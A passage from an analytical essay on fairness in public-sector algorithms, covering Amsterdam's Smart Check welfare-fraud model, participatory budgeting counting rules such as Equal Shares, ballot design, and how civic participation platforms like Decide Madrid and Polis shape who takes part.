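According to Lighthouse Reports, the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The original model had favoured both women and Dutch applicants. The new model also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems.

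Lighthouse Reports thinks the extra investigations happened because the threshold was too low, as the model was trained on data in which suspicious cases were far more common than in real life. Raising the threshold would have fixed that. The reason the bias reversed is less clear. The applicants may have differed from those in the training data, which would make this an emergent bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense, or the correction may have gone too far.

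Chance may also have contributed to the bias. For example, if half of 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean that it wrongly flagged 146 women and 120 men. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in thirteen. Three months of applications were probably too few to rule out chance, though this doesn't show that the bias was an accident.

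The City of Amsterdam gives a more favourable account in its overview of the project, saying that the model appeared to do better than the old method, that false positives fell and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Given the numbers, it is fair to call the bias analysis inconclusive, but the claim about performance is more doubtful. The model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. Lighthouse Reports' analysis also has limits. Privacy law required the organisation to send its tests to the city and rely on the totals it got back, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

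In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another twelve months of testing, but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. The city council backed the alderman the following April. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

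### Whether to build it at all

Some critics had opposed Smart Check before the pilot's results were known. The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, heard about the plan in late 2021. Its criticism led the city to use fewer variables and to drop the applicant's age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate and threatened people's rights.

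De Zwart agreed that better measurement could not fix the project. He thought it wrong to judge people by patterns in other people's behavior. In November 2023, he told the city that nobody had shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. He also asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

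None of the four measures of fairness can answer this objection, because each compares one group with another. If the city had needlessly investigated every applicant, the false positive rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants would have been equal. The handbook rightly tells developers to discuss what fairness means with people whom a model may affect, but people who can only help choose a measure cannot reject the model.

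De Koning replied that the Participation Council would never have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion" in the group and its members feared another scandal. This explains why they opposed it but does not answer their objections. Officials who are not on benefits may also be poor judges of how recipients feel. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which people who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI in welfare decisions, even when the researchers rewarded them for realistic answers.

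Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, replied more convincingly that stopping Smart Check meant going back to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The alderman had stopped the model because the city could not be certain that it did not discriminate, but the caseworkers could not have met that standard either. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, likewise asked why people hold software to a higher standard than human staff.

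Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council accepted the point about caseworkers and said that her group had always called the existing system discriminatory. Berkers's argument shows that the city should not have treated the old process as a safe default, but not that it should have kept the model, because it had other options. The city could have investigated fewer people, chosen some of them at random, or tried to correct the caseworkers' bias as carefully as it had tried to correct the model's. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

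### After Smart Check

Amsterdam has not revived the project. "Niente, zero, nada," Bodaar said in March 2025 about using AI to evaluate welfare applicants. In April 2026, the Dutch government's public register of algorithms listed Smart Check as out of use. In the register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city still says that the model treats different groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it is better at choosing which applications to investigate. The city wrote this before the pilot. It last changed the entry in September 2025 but has not added the pilot's results, so a resident who looked up Smart Check might not understand why it ended.

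Dutch cities, including Amsterdam itself, had already abandoned similar systems. Amsterdam and Leiden once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that rated applicants partly by their education, neighbourhood, gender and whether they had children. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts that Rotterdam suspended its algorithm after journalists found that it used clothing and fluency in Dutch to rank recipients and singled out single mothers with migrant backgrounds. Rotterdam said it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often. Nissewaard, a smaller municipality, stopped using its program after reviewers found that it could give different results for the same input, according to a government answer to the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

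The practice has not ended, however. According to a motion in the Tweede Kamer's 2024–25 session, Dutch public bodies were still using algorithms with opaque risk indicators to select people for fraud checks. In France, campaigners were taking the national welfare authority to court in 2025 over an algorithm that they said discriminated against disabled people and people on low incomes. The authority confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. In the United States, Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud.

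Amsterdam still uses algorithms in decisions about people with little money, but the newer ones are mostly used to offer help. Since July 2025, the *Discharge advice tool* has helped staff decide who qualifies for relief from municipal taxes. It can only recommend granting a request, and all other requests go to an employee in the usual way. A wrong recommendation costs the city a little money, without any loss to the resident.

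The tool can still be unfair. It uses the applicant's age, which the city had removed from Smart Check after the Participation Council called it discriminatory. People it recommends can skip some of the paperwork. If it tends to overlook eligible applicants of a certain age, those applicants have to submit more documents and wait longer for the same relief. By the logic of the city's own handbook, a system that helps people should be assessed by comparing the eligible people it misses in each group. The false positive share would not detect those misses.

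## Counting votes: two rules that treat everyone alike and disagree

Amsterdam's officials found that several reasonable measures of fairness gave different results for the same model. A city that runs participatory budgeting has a similar problem, because two counting rules that both treat every resident alike can select different projects from the same ballots.

### The two rules

Most cities use the greedy rule. Staff rank the projects by number of votes and fund them in that order, skipping any that cost more than the money left.

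The Method of Equal Shares, which three computer scientists proposed for participatory budgeting in 2021, divides the budget equally among the voters. Each voter's share can go only to projects she voted for. A project is affordable if its supporters have enough left between them to pay its full cost. The rule funds affordable projects one at a time, deducts each project's cost from its supporters' shares, and stops when no remaining project is affordable.

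Suppose ten voters have a budget of 100. Six of them approve projects A and B, which cost 50 each, and the other four approve project C, which costs 40. The greedy rule funds A and B, which have six votes each, and spends the whole budget.

Equal Shares gives each voter 10. A and B are tied at first, and alphabetical order breaks the tie in favor of A. A's six supporters hold 60, so they can buy it for about 8.33 each. They then have 10 left between them, too little for B. C's four supporters hold exactly 40, so the rule funds C.

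| | Greedy rule | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | A and B | A and C |
| Money spent | 100 | 90 |
| Approvals satisfied | 12 | 10 |
| Voters left with nothing | 4 | 0 |

Equal Shares also needs a way to decide which affordable project to buy next. Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting*, give the formal version. Let *b*ᵢ be the money in voter *i*'s wallet, and let *u*ᵢ(*p*) be the benefit she gets from project *p*. Cities that use the rule usually take this benefit to be the project's cost if she approves it and zero if she does not. For each project, one looks for the number α that satisfies

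cost(*p*) = Σ min(*b*ᵢ, α × *u*ᵢ(*p*)),

where the sum runs over all voters. The rule buys the project with the lowest α. On approval ballots, α is the fraction of the bill that the largest payer has to cover. It starts at 1/6 for A and B and 1/4 for C, so A comes before C.

The rule often stops with a lot of money unspent. Suppose one of C's supporters also approves A. Seven people now share A's cost and pay 7.14 each, which leaves her with 2.86. C's supporters then have only 32.86 between them, which is too little to fund C, so the rule stops after spending 50. C would have been funded if she had not also approved A.

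A common repair, called Add1, reruns the count with slightly larger wallets, and keeps enlarging them until no further project fits the real budget or the next increase would overspend it. With 12 in each wallet, C's supporters can just afford it once A is funded, and the city funds both for 90. In citywide counts of Polish elections, Faliszewski and colleagues found that Equal Shares spent an average of 32% of the budget without a repair and 98% with Add1.

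### Anonymity and neutrality

Voting theorists express equal treatment as two conditions on a rule *f*. The rule takes the budget, the projects' costs and the ballots, and returns a set of funded projects.

*Anonymity* requires that the result stay the same however the voters exchange ballots. If *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ are the ballots and σ is any reordering of the voters, then *f*(*A*σ₍₁₎, …, *A*σ₍ₙ₎) = *f*(*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ).

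*Neutrality*, in the narrow sense of treating options equally, requires that a project's name not affect whether it wins. Let τ be any way of exchanging the projects' names, and let τ(*E*) be the election *E* with the names exchanged on every ballot and in the list of costs. A neutral rule *f* satisfies *f*(τ(*E*)) = τ(*f*(*E*)), so the same projects win under their new names.

The greedy rule is anonymous because it uses only the number of votes for each project, not who cast them. Equal Shares is anonymous because every wallet starts with the same amount, so two voters who exchanged ballots would also exchange payments, and the same projects would win. Neither rule refers to a project's name, so both are also neutral, except in a tie.

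No rule that always produces a single set of winners can avoid the exception. In the example, swapping the names A and B changes nothing, because the two projects have the same cost and the same supporters. A strictly neutral rule would therefore have to fund both or neither, but under Equal Shares there is only enough money for one. A city can draw lots, which at least gives both projects the same chance.

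Neutrality also allows a rule to treat projects differently because of their cost. Under the greedy rule, cost matters only when a project no longer fits the remaining budget. Under Equal Shares it matters throughout, since a project that costs twice as much needs twice as much money from its supporters. Neither condition covers anything that happens before the count. Both rules would count the late bus's few votes correctly, even though it got so few because hardly anyone saw the proposal.

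So anonymity and neutrality cannot settle which rule is fairer. The greedy rule gives every vote the same weight in a project's total, and A and B each beat C by six votes to four, whereas Equal Shares gives every voter the same amount of money to direct. If each funded project's cost is divided equally among its supporters, the six voters who support A and B are credited with 16.7 each under the greedy rule, and the four who support C with nothing. Under Equal Shares, the six are credited with 8.3 each and the four with 10 each.

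Under the greedy rule, a group can win the whole budget without being a majority, so "majority rule" would be the wrong name for the first idea. Nelissen (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam*, describes a town whose four districts have 10,000, 9,900, 9,800 and 9,700 residents. If everyone votes for every project in their own district and no others, and each district has enough projects to use up the budget, the largest district gets all the money with about a quarter of the votes.

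### What voters want to fill in

Both rules work with several kinds of ballot. Warsaw lets residents approve up to 15 local projects, Kraków has them rank three, and Gdańsk has given them five points to distribute. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (Yang, Hausladen and colleagues, 2023) reports that it is unclear how officials choose between these formats and that they have few studies to draw on.

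Yang and colleagues had 180 students in Zurich vote on 24 projects in a fictional budget of 60,000 francs. Most of the projects came from a real vote in the city. Each student filled in six ballots: approve any number of projects, approve five, distribute five points, distribute ten points, rank five projects, and distribute ten points among those five. The students could earn up to 20 francs extra, depending on how much money their chosen projects won.

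They found free approval the easiest format and five points the hardest. But free approval came last when they ranked the formats for use by a city, mainly because it didn't let them show priorities. Their favourites were ranking five projects and distributing ten points among five. How well a format expressed their preferences strongly predicted whether they recommended it, while ease of use made almost no difference.

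Yang and colleagues cite an earlier online experiment that found the opposite. Fairstein, Benadè and Gal had more than 1,800 people each use one format, and those who simply picked up to five projects rated theirs highest. People who try only one ballot may not notice what it keeps them from expressing. But the Zurich students all saw the formats in the same order, with the two favourites at the end, so practice may have helped those two. Wellings, Heravan and colleagues (2023), in *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting*, also found that voters like simple methods but prefer distributing points to ranking.

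Changing the ballot altered the winners less than changing the counting rule did, and every format except free approval spread support across the projects similarly. Equal Shares was also less sensitive to the ballot than a citywide greedy count. When Faliszewski and colleagues converted points and rankings from four Polish cities into plain approvals, 78–87% of the money under Equal Shares still went to the original winners, compared with 39–42% under the greedy count. A city that uses Equal Shares can therefore probably choose a simple ballot without changing the outcome much.

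The ballot can also affect what people propose. In Wrocław, where each resident could vote for only one local and one citywide project, the data suggest that few people bothered to submit small projects.

### Which result looked fairer

In the second part of the Zurich experiment, the students compared two sets of winners from the same list of projects, based on the votes of 200 simulated residents. They saw the greedy rule only as "Method A" and Equal Shares only as "Method B". On a five-point fairness scale, they gave the greedy outcome an average of 2.99 and the Equal Shares outcome 3.61, and 87% considered Equal Shares fairer. They were also more satisfied with it.

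Each student then got one of three explanations. The first described how the rules work. The second showed how much each rule had spent on projects that each simulated voter supported. The third compared spending across districts and topics with the population and the votes. All three raised the fairness rating of Equal Shares, which then averaged 3.93, while the greedy rule's average stayed at 2.97.

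The greedy rule's fairness rating fell among students whose explanation showed spending by district and topic, where Equal Shares tends to do well. It rose among those whose explanation showed the spread across individual voters, which revealed that the greedy rule left more people with nothing but gave others a lot. So a city that explains its count by district also makes a case for Equal Shares, even if it doesn't intend to.

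Among participants who read how the rules work, 87% said they understood the greedy rule well, but only 49% said the same of Equal Shares. They still trusted Equal Shares more. But they were university students with nothing at stake in the simulated result. A resident whose project has just lost may be less willing to trust a calculation she can't follow.

### Aarau

The Swiss city of Aarau drew on the Zurich results for its first participatory budget, in June 2023. Residents had 50,000 francs to spend on 33 projects. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, each voter distributed ten points among at least three projects, and the city used Equal Shares with the Add1 repair. It had explained the rule in advance, stressing that cheaper projects would need fewer votes to win.

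Equal Shares funded 17 projects, which covered every district. On the same ballots, the greedy rule would have funded seven, all either citywide or in the central district. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) reports that Equal Shares left out the third and sixth most popular projects, both expensive, and funded 12 cheaper ones instead.

The comparison probably overstates what the counting rule alone achieved. Residents knew the rule when they wrote their proposals, and the average proposal in Aarau took up a 48.4% smaller share of the budget than is typical under the greedy rule. If the city had announced a greedy count, people might have proposed and supported different projects. Seventeen winners are also not necessarily better than seven, since they split the same budget into smaller shares.

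### Amsterdam and Warsaw

The Aarau result comes from one small vote. Nelissen recounted the votes for 35 budgets that Amsterdam's districts had run between 2019 and 2022 with a version of the greedy rule. The median budget was €250,000, with 34 projects and 3,218 votes. Equal Shares would have allocated 17% or 21% of the budget differently, depending on how he dealt with unspent money.

The share of voters who got at least one project they had approved would have risen from 94% to 96% or 97%. That gain is small, but it would have roughly halved the number of voters left with nothing, and in a typical vote about 70 more people would have had a winning project. Spending would also have been more evenly spread across voters, but slightly less money would have gone to projects the average voter approved. According to Nelissen, a minority who had been getting little would have gained, and the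 better-served majority would have lost.

In Geuzenveld-Slotermeer in 2022, the greedy rule funded water fountains for €75,000 and a playground makeover for €72,000. For almost the same total, Equal Shares would have funded 14 other projects, including ping-pong, karaoke, sports lessons for women and a €30,000 scheme to reduce loneliness among the elderly. Nelissen thinks this kind of mix represents residents better, but across the 15 budgets with labelled topics, the improvement in matching voters' priorities was not statistically significant.

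The difference can be much larger elsewhere. In a citywide count of Warsaw's votes, Faliszewski and colleagues found that Equal Shares would reduce the proportion of voters with no winning project from 16% to 6%. In the Warsaw district of Bielany in 2020, education projects got 33% of the votes. They received 5% of the money under the greedy rule and would have received 26% under Equal Shares.

Other cities can check their own past votes. Pabulib, an open library of participatory budgeting data, now shows the official winners of many approval votes beside the projects that would have won under Equal Shares.

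### The case for the greedy rule

The greedy rule is much easier to explain, as the Zurich students' answers suggest. A resident can check the result with a list of vote totals and a calculator. Nelissen, who thinks Equal Shares is fairer, accepts that voters may trust the greedy rule more because they understand it.

The greedy rule also comes close to maximising total support. Faliszewski and colleagues state that if one more project could be added to the greedy winners, their total benefit to voters would be at least as high as that of any set within the budget. This assumes that a voter gets twice as much from an approved project that costs twice as much. On that assumption, the greedy rule beat Equal Shares by 13% in citywide counts for Warsaw, the largest gap they found. But Equal Shares did 43% better there when benefit was measured by the number of approved projects each voter gets.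 So the claim that the greedy rule satisfies people most depends on whether a large park is worth more to its supporters than several small ones, which approval ballots don't record.

The strongest complaint against Equal Shares is that it can drop a project that most voters want. In the worked example, six people out of ten lose B so that four can have C. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (Maharjan, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2024) compared the two rules on 345 past elections. Equal Shares tended to drop expensive projects even when they were among the four most popular. It shifted funding from public space, urban greenery and public transport to welfare, education and culture.

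Maharjan and colleagues call this a loss and gain of "impact", but they relied on the labels attached to proposals and did not measure what finished projects achieved. The elections had all used the greedy rule, so people had written their proposals for it. Aarau and the Polish town of Wieliczka actually used Equal Shares, and their losses in public space and greenery were smaller.

Pournaras suggests splitting large projects into stages and funding them over several years. This would work for a network of bicycle lanes, where each stretch is useful by itself, but not for a footbridge, which is useless until it is finished. A city that wants residents to decide on footbridges could put them to a separate vote, or use the greedy rule and accept that some voters will get nothing.

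### Voting for oneself and for the city

Both rules treat a ballot as showing what the voter wants, but some voters try to judge what would be good for everyone. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes an attempt to count both wants and judgments. Every year a foundation in Winterthur, Switzerland, invites residents chosen by lot to distribute about 400,000 francs to cultural projects. In 2024 the residents allocated half the money by voting with Equal Shares and the other half in group discussions. As a result, the group never discussed the most popular projects, and some members were unsure whether to follow their own taste or judge for the city.

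For 2025, the 38 members agreed on eight aims, such as arousing curiosity, bringing people together and supporting newcomers. They voted on how much weight each aim should have, and on how to split the budget between the aims and their own votes. Their answers for the aims' share ranged from 20% to 80% but averaged almost exactly half, so they chose 50:50.

Each aim then had a wallet too. The total budget was about 380,000 francs. Each member's wallet held 5,000 francs, and the wallet for curiosity, which had a weight of 19%, held about 36,000. Small groups discussed how well the projects served each aim and awarded points to the projects. Members then distributed 20 points each individually, and the algorithm combined both sets of points. It funded 43 of 121 proposals and produced "voting receipts" that showed how much money from each person's and each aim's wallet went to every winner.

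Yang and Scheurer concede that it is debatable whether this is still proportional, since the aims have unequal wallets and discussion shapes how the groups spend the money. Equal Shares normally protects a minority by giving its members money that nobody else can spend. Here that protection covers only half the budget, and a member who cares most about local history has to accept its weight of 6%, although she had a say in setting the weights. The method also took several sessions with 38 willing people, which a city could hardly ask of thousands of voters.

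### Legitimacy, and AI that votes for residents

Pournaras goes further, arguing that proportional rules make decisions more legitimate and protect democracy against errors when AI votes on people's behalf. His article mainly summarises studies by his own research group.

The evidence on legitimacy comes from surveys in Aarau, which Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues analyse in *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (2025). Pournaras reports that after the vote, 26% more people preferred the new methods and 44% more found them fairer. But 3,593 people answered the survey before the vote and only 808 the one after it, and those who stayed may have been the keenest. Aarau had also promoted the rule, and there was no similar city with a greedy count for comparison. He also says that altruism and willingness to compromise explain who changed their minds, and suggests that using such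 rules strengthens these values, but the surveys could equally mean that altruistic people like proportional rules.

The claim about AI rests on *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024). The researchers gave language models descriptions of real voters, including their age, political interests and the kinds of project they favoured, and asked the models to vote as those people would. In US presidential elections, the models made the same choice as the voter 84.5% of the time. On Aarau's actual ballots, the match was under 6% by a measure that compares projects in pairs.

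The AI and human winners matched much more closely than the ballots did. Under Equal Shares and a similar proportional rule, the AI and human results for Aarau agreed by about 70% on average, 31.6% more than under the greedy rule. Part of this advantage arises because the proportional rules pick more winners, and larger sets overlap more by chance. Two random sets of 17 projects from 33 would have about nine in common, or just over half, while two random sets of seven would share only one or two. When Majumdar and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal numbers of winners, the advantage fell to 22.8%.

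They attribute the rest to cheap projects, which need little support to win under Equal Shares and so tend to keep winning when the ballots change. That is helpful if the changes are errors. But if almost entirely wrong ballots still produce most of the right winners, correct ballots may not have much influence on the result either. A city should want a rule that resists bad predictions and still responds when residents change their minds, but the study tested only whether the rule resists bad predictions.

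Majumdar and colleagues also tested whether AI could stand in for people who don't vote. They removed the ballots of Aarau voters with low political engagement, low trust or weak digital skills, and replaced them with AI ballots. The AI ballots restored some of the original winners, and worked better for these voters than for voters picked at random. The models they used, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, are several generations old, and newer ones may predict ballots better.

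Majumdar and colleagues say they do not advocate replacing people who abstain with AI. Their experiment could not show that this would work, because its "abstainers" had all voted, so the researchers already knew their preferences. About 88% of Aarau's eligible residents did not vote, and an AI's guesses about them cannot be checked against ballots.

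## Who can take part, and what the platform shows them

A counting rule can't help people who don't vote. A platform's design also affects which proposals visitors read and which views reach officials, all before any votes are counted. The night-shift cleaner who proposed a late bus would face these effects one after another.

### Getting an account

Her town first needs to have a platform. In *La participació ciutadana digital a la província de Barcelona*, Martí-Costa and Conde López (2022) examined the 310 municipalities of Barcelona province outside the city itself. In late 2021, 18% of those with up to 5,000 inhabitants had a participation platform, compared with 89% of those with more than 50,000. Of the small towns with a platform, 42% had never published anything on it for residents to take part in. Only about one small town in ten therefore had a platform in use, compared with nearly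 eight in ten of the largest.

The correlation with size may not be causal, because towns that already had a well-developed participation policy were also more likely to have an active platform. The price of the software is probably not the main obstacle, because the provincial government installs and hosts Decidim for municipalities that want it.

Decide Madrid, the city's participation site, requires more proof of identity for more consequential actions, according to *Expanding and Strengthening Engagement on Decide Madrid*, an evaluation for the city council by Noveck, Gambrell and colleagues (2022). Anyone can register with a username, an email address and a password, and then post a proposal or start a debate. To support someone else's proposal, a resident has to verify her account, which she can do online with a street address and a mobile phone number. To vote, she also has to give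 the number of a passport, national identity card or residence card.

These checks help prevent people from voting more than once, but they also turn away some people who are entitled to vote, such as a resident who doesn't want to give officials her passport number. Stricter checks do more of both. A city can count the people who started to register and gave up, but not those who never tried.

Madrid limits the damage by using its strictest check only for votes. Residents can also take part in person at 26 offices, with help from trained staff. Barcelona City Council's *Decidim Barcelona, technology to encourage participation* likewise names the digital divide as an obstacle to using the city's platform and mentions support points for residents.

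### Who registers and who speaks

Noveck and colleagues had self-reported figures on the age, sex and district of Decide Madrid's users. About a third of the 668,244 registered users left out their age or sex, so any gaps between groups are approximate. The city supplied no data on income, work or education. The figures also don't show whether blind residents or recent migrants find the site harder to use.

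The site seems to lose different groups at different stages. People under 30 made up fewer than 6% of registered users, and those aged 30 or younger made up 6.2% of proposers. Young people who register therefore seem to propose about as often as everyone else, and most of their underrepresentation arises before registration. When civil servants surveyed 75 people aged 13 to 31, 67% had never heard of the site, though a survey that small is weak evidence. People aged 65 or over are underrepresented at both stages, making up 23% of the population but 17% of registered users and 12.2% of proposers. *Public deliberation and participation in the Madrid City Council budgets (2016-2018)* (2019) reports that residents aged 35 to 49 were the most active in the city's participatory budgets.

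Men outnumber women in every section of the site that Noveck and colleagues examined, even though more women than men are registered. In the debates, 1,300 participants said they were men and 580 said they were women. That gap would disappear only if nearly all of the 750 who did not state their sex were women. In the city's own consultations, men outnumbered women by 12,651 to 9,332, and only 280 people did not state their sex.

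Identity checks can't explain the gender gap in the debates, because anyone with a basic account can join them. Noveck and colleagues say the cause needs more research. They mention online harassment as a possible reason, but most people use the site under a pseudonym. Madrid's gender gap is not unusual. Nearly 75% of users of Mudamos, a Brazilian platform for citizens' initiatives, are men.

Some evidence on income comes from the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul, which let residents vote online on part of its budget. Researchers asked online voters whether they would have taken part without the online option. *Effects of the internet on participation* estimates from their answers that online voting raised total turnout by 8.2%. The people it attracted tended to be younger, male and better off. This is closer to a causal estimate than Madrid's figures, but it depends on people knowing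 what they would have done.

A platform can therefore widen participation while making it less equal, but this does not necessarily change the result. In the state's 2014 vote, online and offline voters were different kinds of people but made much the same choices.

### Getting past a threshold

Once the cleaner has posted her proposal, she needs support. On Decide Madrid, a proposal has twelve months to win the support of 1% of residents over 16, which meant 28,564 people in 2022. Users had posted more than 28,000 proposals since 2015, but only two, both from the site's first year, had reached 1%. The site moves a proposal to the top of the page when it reaches 1%, according to *Online platforms of public participation* (2020), so the proposal doesn't have the best position while it is still looking for those supporters.

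A 45-day debate and a public vote follow. Spain's constitution does not allow binding referendums, so the council studies each winning proposal and may reject it. The council created a climate monitoring commission in response to one of the two proposals and rejected the other, which asked for a single public transport ticket.

Residents gave proposals 1,111,469 supports in 2015 and 32,226 in 2020. The 2020 total could have passed at most one proposal, and only if nearly all the supports had gone to it. Noveck and colleagues suggest that the high threshold and the lack of results discouraged people. The timing fits, but the site may also have lost its novelty. Falling participation also contributed to the lack of results, because it made the fixed threshold harder to reach. Duplicate proposals made it harder still by splitting support. In 2021 two users separately proposed stricter fines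 for people who don't clean up after their dogs, and each proposal got just over 1,000 supports.

Political leaders, rather than programmers, chose what share of members had to endorse a proposal before the Spanish party Podemos would put it to a vote. Deseriis, who compares six decision-making programs in the journal *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, interviewed a member of the team that ran the party's participation portal. The team wanted a threshold of 2% of the membership, the leadership wanted 20%, and they settled on 10%, or more than 50,000 people. Members uploaded thousands of proposals, but Podemos never held a vote on any of them. Three of the team left to work for the city of Madrid, where they set the threshold at 1%. A party and a city differ in many ways, so this comparison can't isolate the threshold's effect, but it is hard to believe that the threshold made no difference.

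Without the threshold, someone else has to choose among the proposals. Barcelona set none when it used Decidim to draw up its strategic city plan, and ordinary citizens wrote nearly 90% of the 10,860 proposals. Facilitators had to combine them after the online stage. Rousseau, the platform of Italy's Five Star Movement, also had no threshold for members' bills, but the party's members of parliament screened them for constitutionality, cost and consistency with the party line. Rousseau also asked members to summarise existing Italian law and comparable foreign law. Deseriis points out that demanding forms exclude people with little time or weak literacy, though he did not measure how many.

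### What a trending list does

The UK government's petition site provides better evidence of causation. In late March 2012 its developers added a box to the homepage showing the six petitions that had gained the most signatures in the past hour. *How digital design shapes political participation* (Hale, John and colleagues, 2018) compares signatures before and after the change, using hourly records of 19,789 petitions. In this natural experiment, nobody assigned visitors to a version of the page, but those who came just before the change probably resembled those who came just after.

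The developers expected the box to attract more signers without affecting which petitions people signed. But the daily total did not rise, and signatures became more concentrated on a few petitions. Hale and colleagues measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every petition gets the same number of signatures and approaches 1 if a single petition gets them all. The coefficient averaged 0.85 in the three months before the change and 0.92 in the three months after.

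A petition's place in the box mattered too. Hale and colleagues compared each petition's hourly signatures with its own average over the previous 18 hours. The first-place petition exceeded its average by 3.8 to 11.3 more signatures an hour than the second-place petition. Third place had a small advantage over fourth, but second had none over third. The box had two columns, with first, third and fifth place on the left, and Hale and colleagues suspect that visitors skimmed down the left side. First place's advantage may not come entirely from the display, since a petition that has just been on the news would reach the top and keep gaining signatures anyway.

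The size of the overall effect is less certain than its direction. The researchers estimate that about 40% of visits passed through the homepage. If all those visitors had signed one of the top petitions, the Gini coefficient would have risen by at most about (1 − 0.85) × 0.40 = 0.06. It rose by 0.07. Hale and colleagues conclude that the box influenced almost everyone who saw it. But a rise above that maximum could also mean that something else contributed, although the calculation is rough and the visitor figures come from a later period. Public interest in the site and the number of new petitions were already falling. The researchers' model puts a break in total signatures at 26 March 2012, close to the change, but the date moved when they used a longer period.

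Concentrating signatures on fewer petitions can help. A petition needed 100,000 signatures for a parliamentary debate, and the number that reached this threshold rose from 3 before the change to 14 after it. If the same signatures had been spread evenly, no petition would have reached it. A trending list in Madrid might have pushed a few proposals over the threshold there, though probably not the one for a late bus.

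### Comments and replies

Platforms also differ in how visitors can discuss a proposal. Consul lets people reply to each other's comments in threads. Your Priorities, an Icelandic platform, shows comments for and against in two columns and allows no replies. Decidim combines the two approaches by letting people mark their comments as positive, negative or neutral and letting others reply.

*Deliberative Platform Design* (Aragón, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2017) studied 18,192 comments on the proposals for Barcelona's city plan. Users marked only 5% of direct comments as negative, but these tended to start the longest and most complex discussions. When someone proposed a municipal ice rink, two favourable comments got no replies. A third comment, which questioned spending public money on winter sports in a Mediterranean city, started a thread of nine.

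Aragón and colleagues conclude that the interface helped to promote deliberation, but they found only a correlation between negative comments and long threads. Everyone used the same interface, so we can't tell what the same people would have written on Consul. Negative comments may be more common on controversial proposals, where people would argue anyway. The statistical test is also weak, because the researchers repeatedly drew samples of 10,000 negative comments from a pool of fewer than 800 and chose the sample sizes to guarantee a significant result.

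They measured the shape of the threads, not their content, so a quarrel would look the same as a careful exchange. With only 1,975 replies in total, at least four-fifths of the proposals had none.

The makers of Polis took the opposite view and left out replies. Deseriis quotes its chief executive, Colin Megill, as saying that "replies, at scale, don't work", because a crowd of 100,000 cannot hold a conversation across a stadium. Without replies, nobody can attack the cleaner for her proposal, but the only way to tell her that the city used to run a night bus, or why it stopped, is to post a separate statement that she may never see.

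Some platforms ask people to vote before they discuss. *Online Assemblies* (2023) points out that this reverses the usual order and asks why people would debate a decision they have already made.

### How Polis sorts people into groups

Polis shows different participants different statements. This helps latecomers, because a new statement can reach some participants without first moving up a list. It also means that Polis has to map opinion from incomplete votes. Grossi (2026) describes the process in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*. Grossi also worked on the white paper *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival*.

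The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. In Grossi's simplified version, a cell contains 1 if the participant approves, 0 if she does not, and a blank if her view is unknown. Polis fills each blank with the average vote on that statement. Suppose 20% of the people who saw "Run buses until 2 a.m." approved of it. Everyone who did not see it gets 0.2, including the cleaner, who would have answered 1. That puts her much closer to the people who disagree with her than to those who agree. The effect is greatest for people who vote on only a few statements, because most of their row is averages. Grossi calls the method crude and objects that it gives people views they never expressed.

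If there are 300 statements, each participant is a point in a space of 300 dimensions, which no screen can show. Polis uses principal component analysis to find the flat surface closest to the points, measured by the sum of their squared distances from it. This tends to preserve the disagreements with the widest spread. A statement that half of the participants approve has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while one that 5% approve has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. A small minority's disagreement may hardly show on the map unless the same people stand apart on many statements.

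Polis then divides the participants into groups with *k*-means, the clustering method that Stinson criticised because it can leave a small group far from any cluster's centre. For much the same reason, Grossi doubts that *k*-means suits democratic deliberation, and points to research on fairer methods.

The mathematics causes these tendencies rather than merely correlating with them. How much they distort a real conversation depends on how people vote and how many blanks they leave.

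The organiser also has more control than the participants, because it frames the question, writes the first statements and decides what to do with the results. Of the six programs he compares, Deseriis therefore ranks Polis among the least equal in letting people set the agenda.

### Which ideas count as representative

Grossi complains that almost everyone wants participation platforms to be inclusive but hardly anyone studies which algorithms would make them so. He proposes treating inclusion and representation as *computational problems*, meaning tasks defined precisely enough for a step-by-step procedure to solve. One such task is to choose *k* of the proposed ideas that together fairly represent the participants. An algorithm can do this by scoring each possible set of *k* ideas and picking the highest-scoring one.

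The difficulty is choosing the score. Let ℓ be the number of ideas in the set that a participant approves. *Harmonic scoring* gives her 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/ℓ points, so each further idea she approves adds less than the one before. *Coverage* gives her one point if she approves at least one idea in the set, and zero otherwise.

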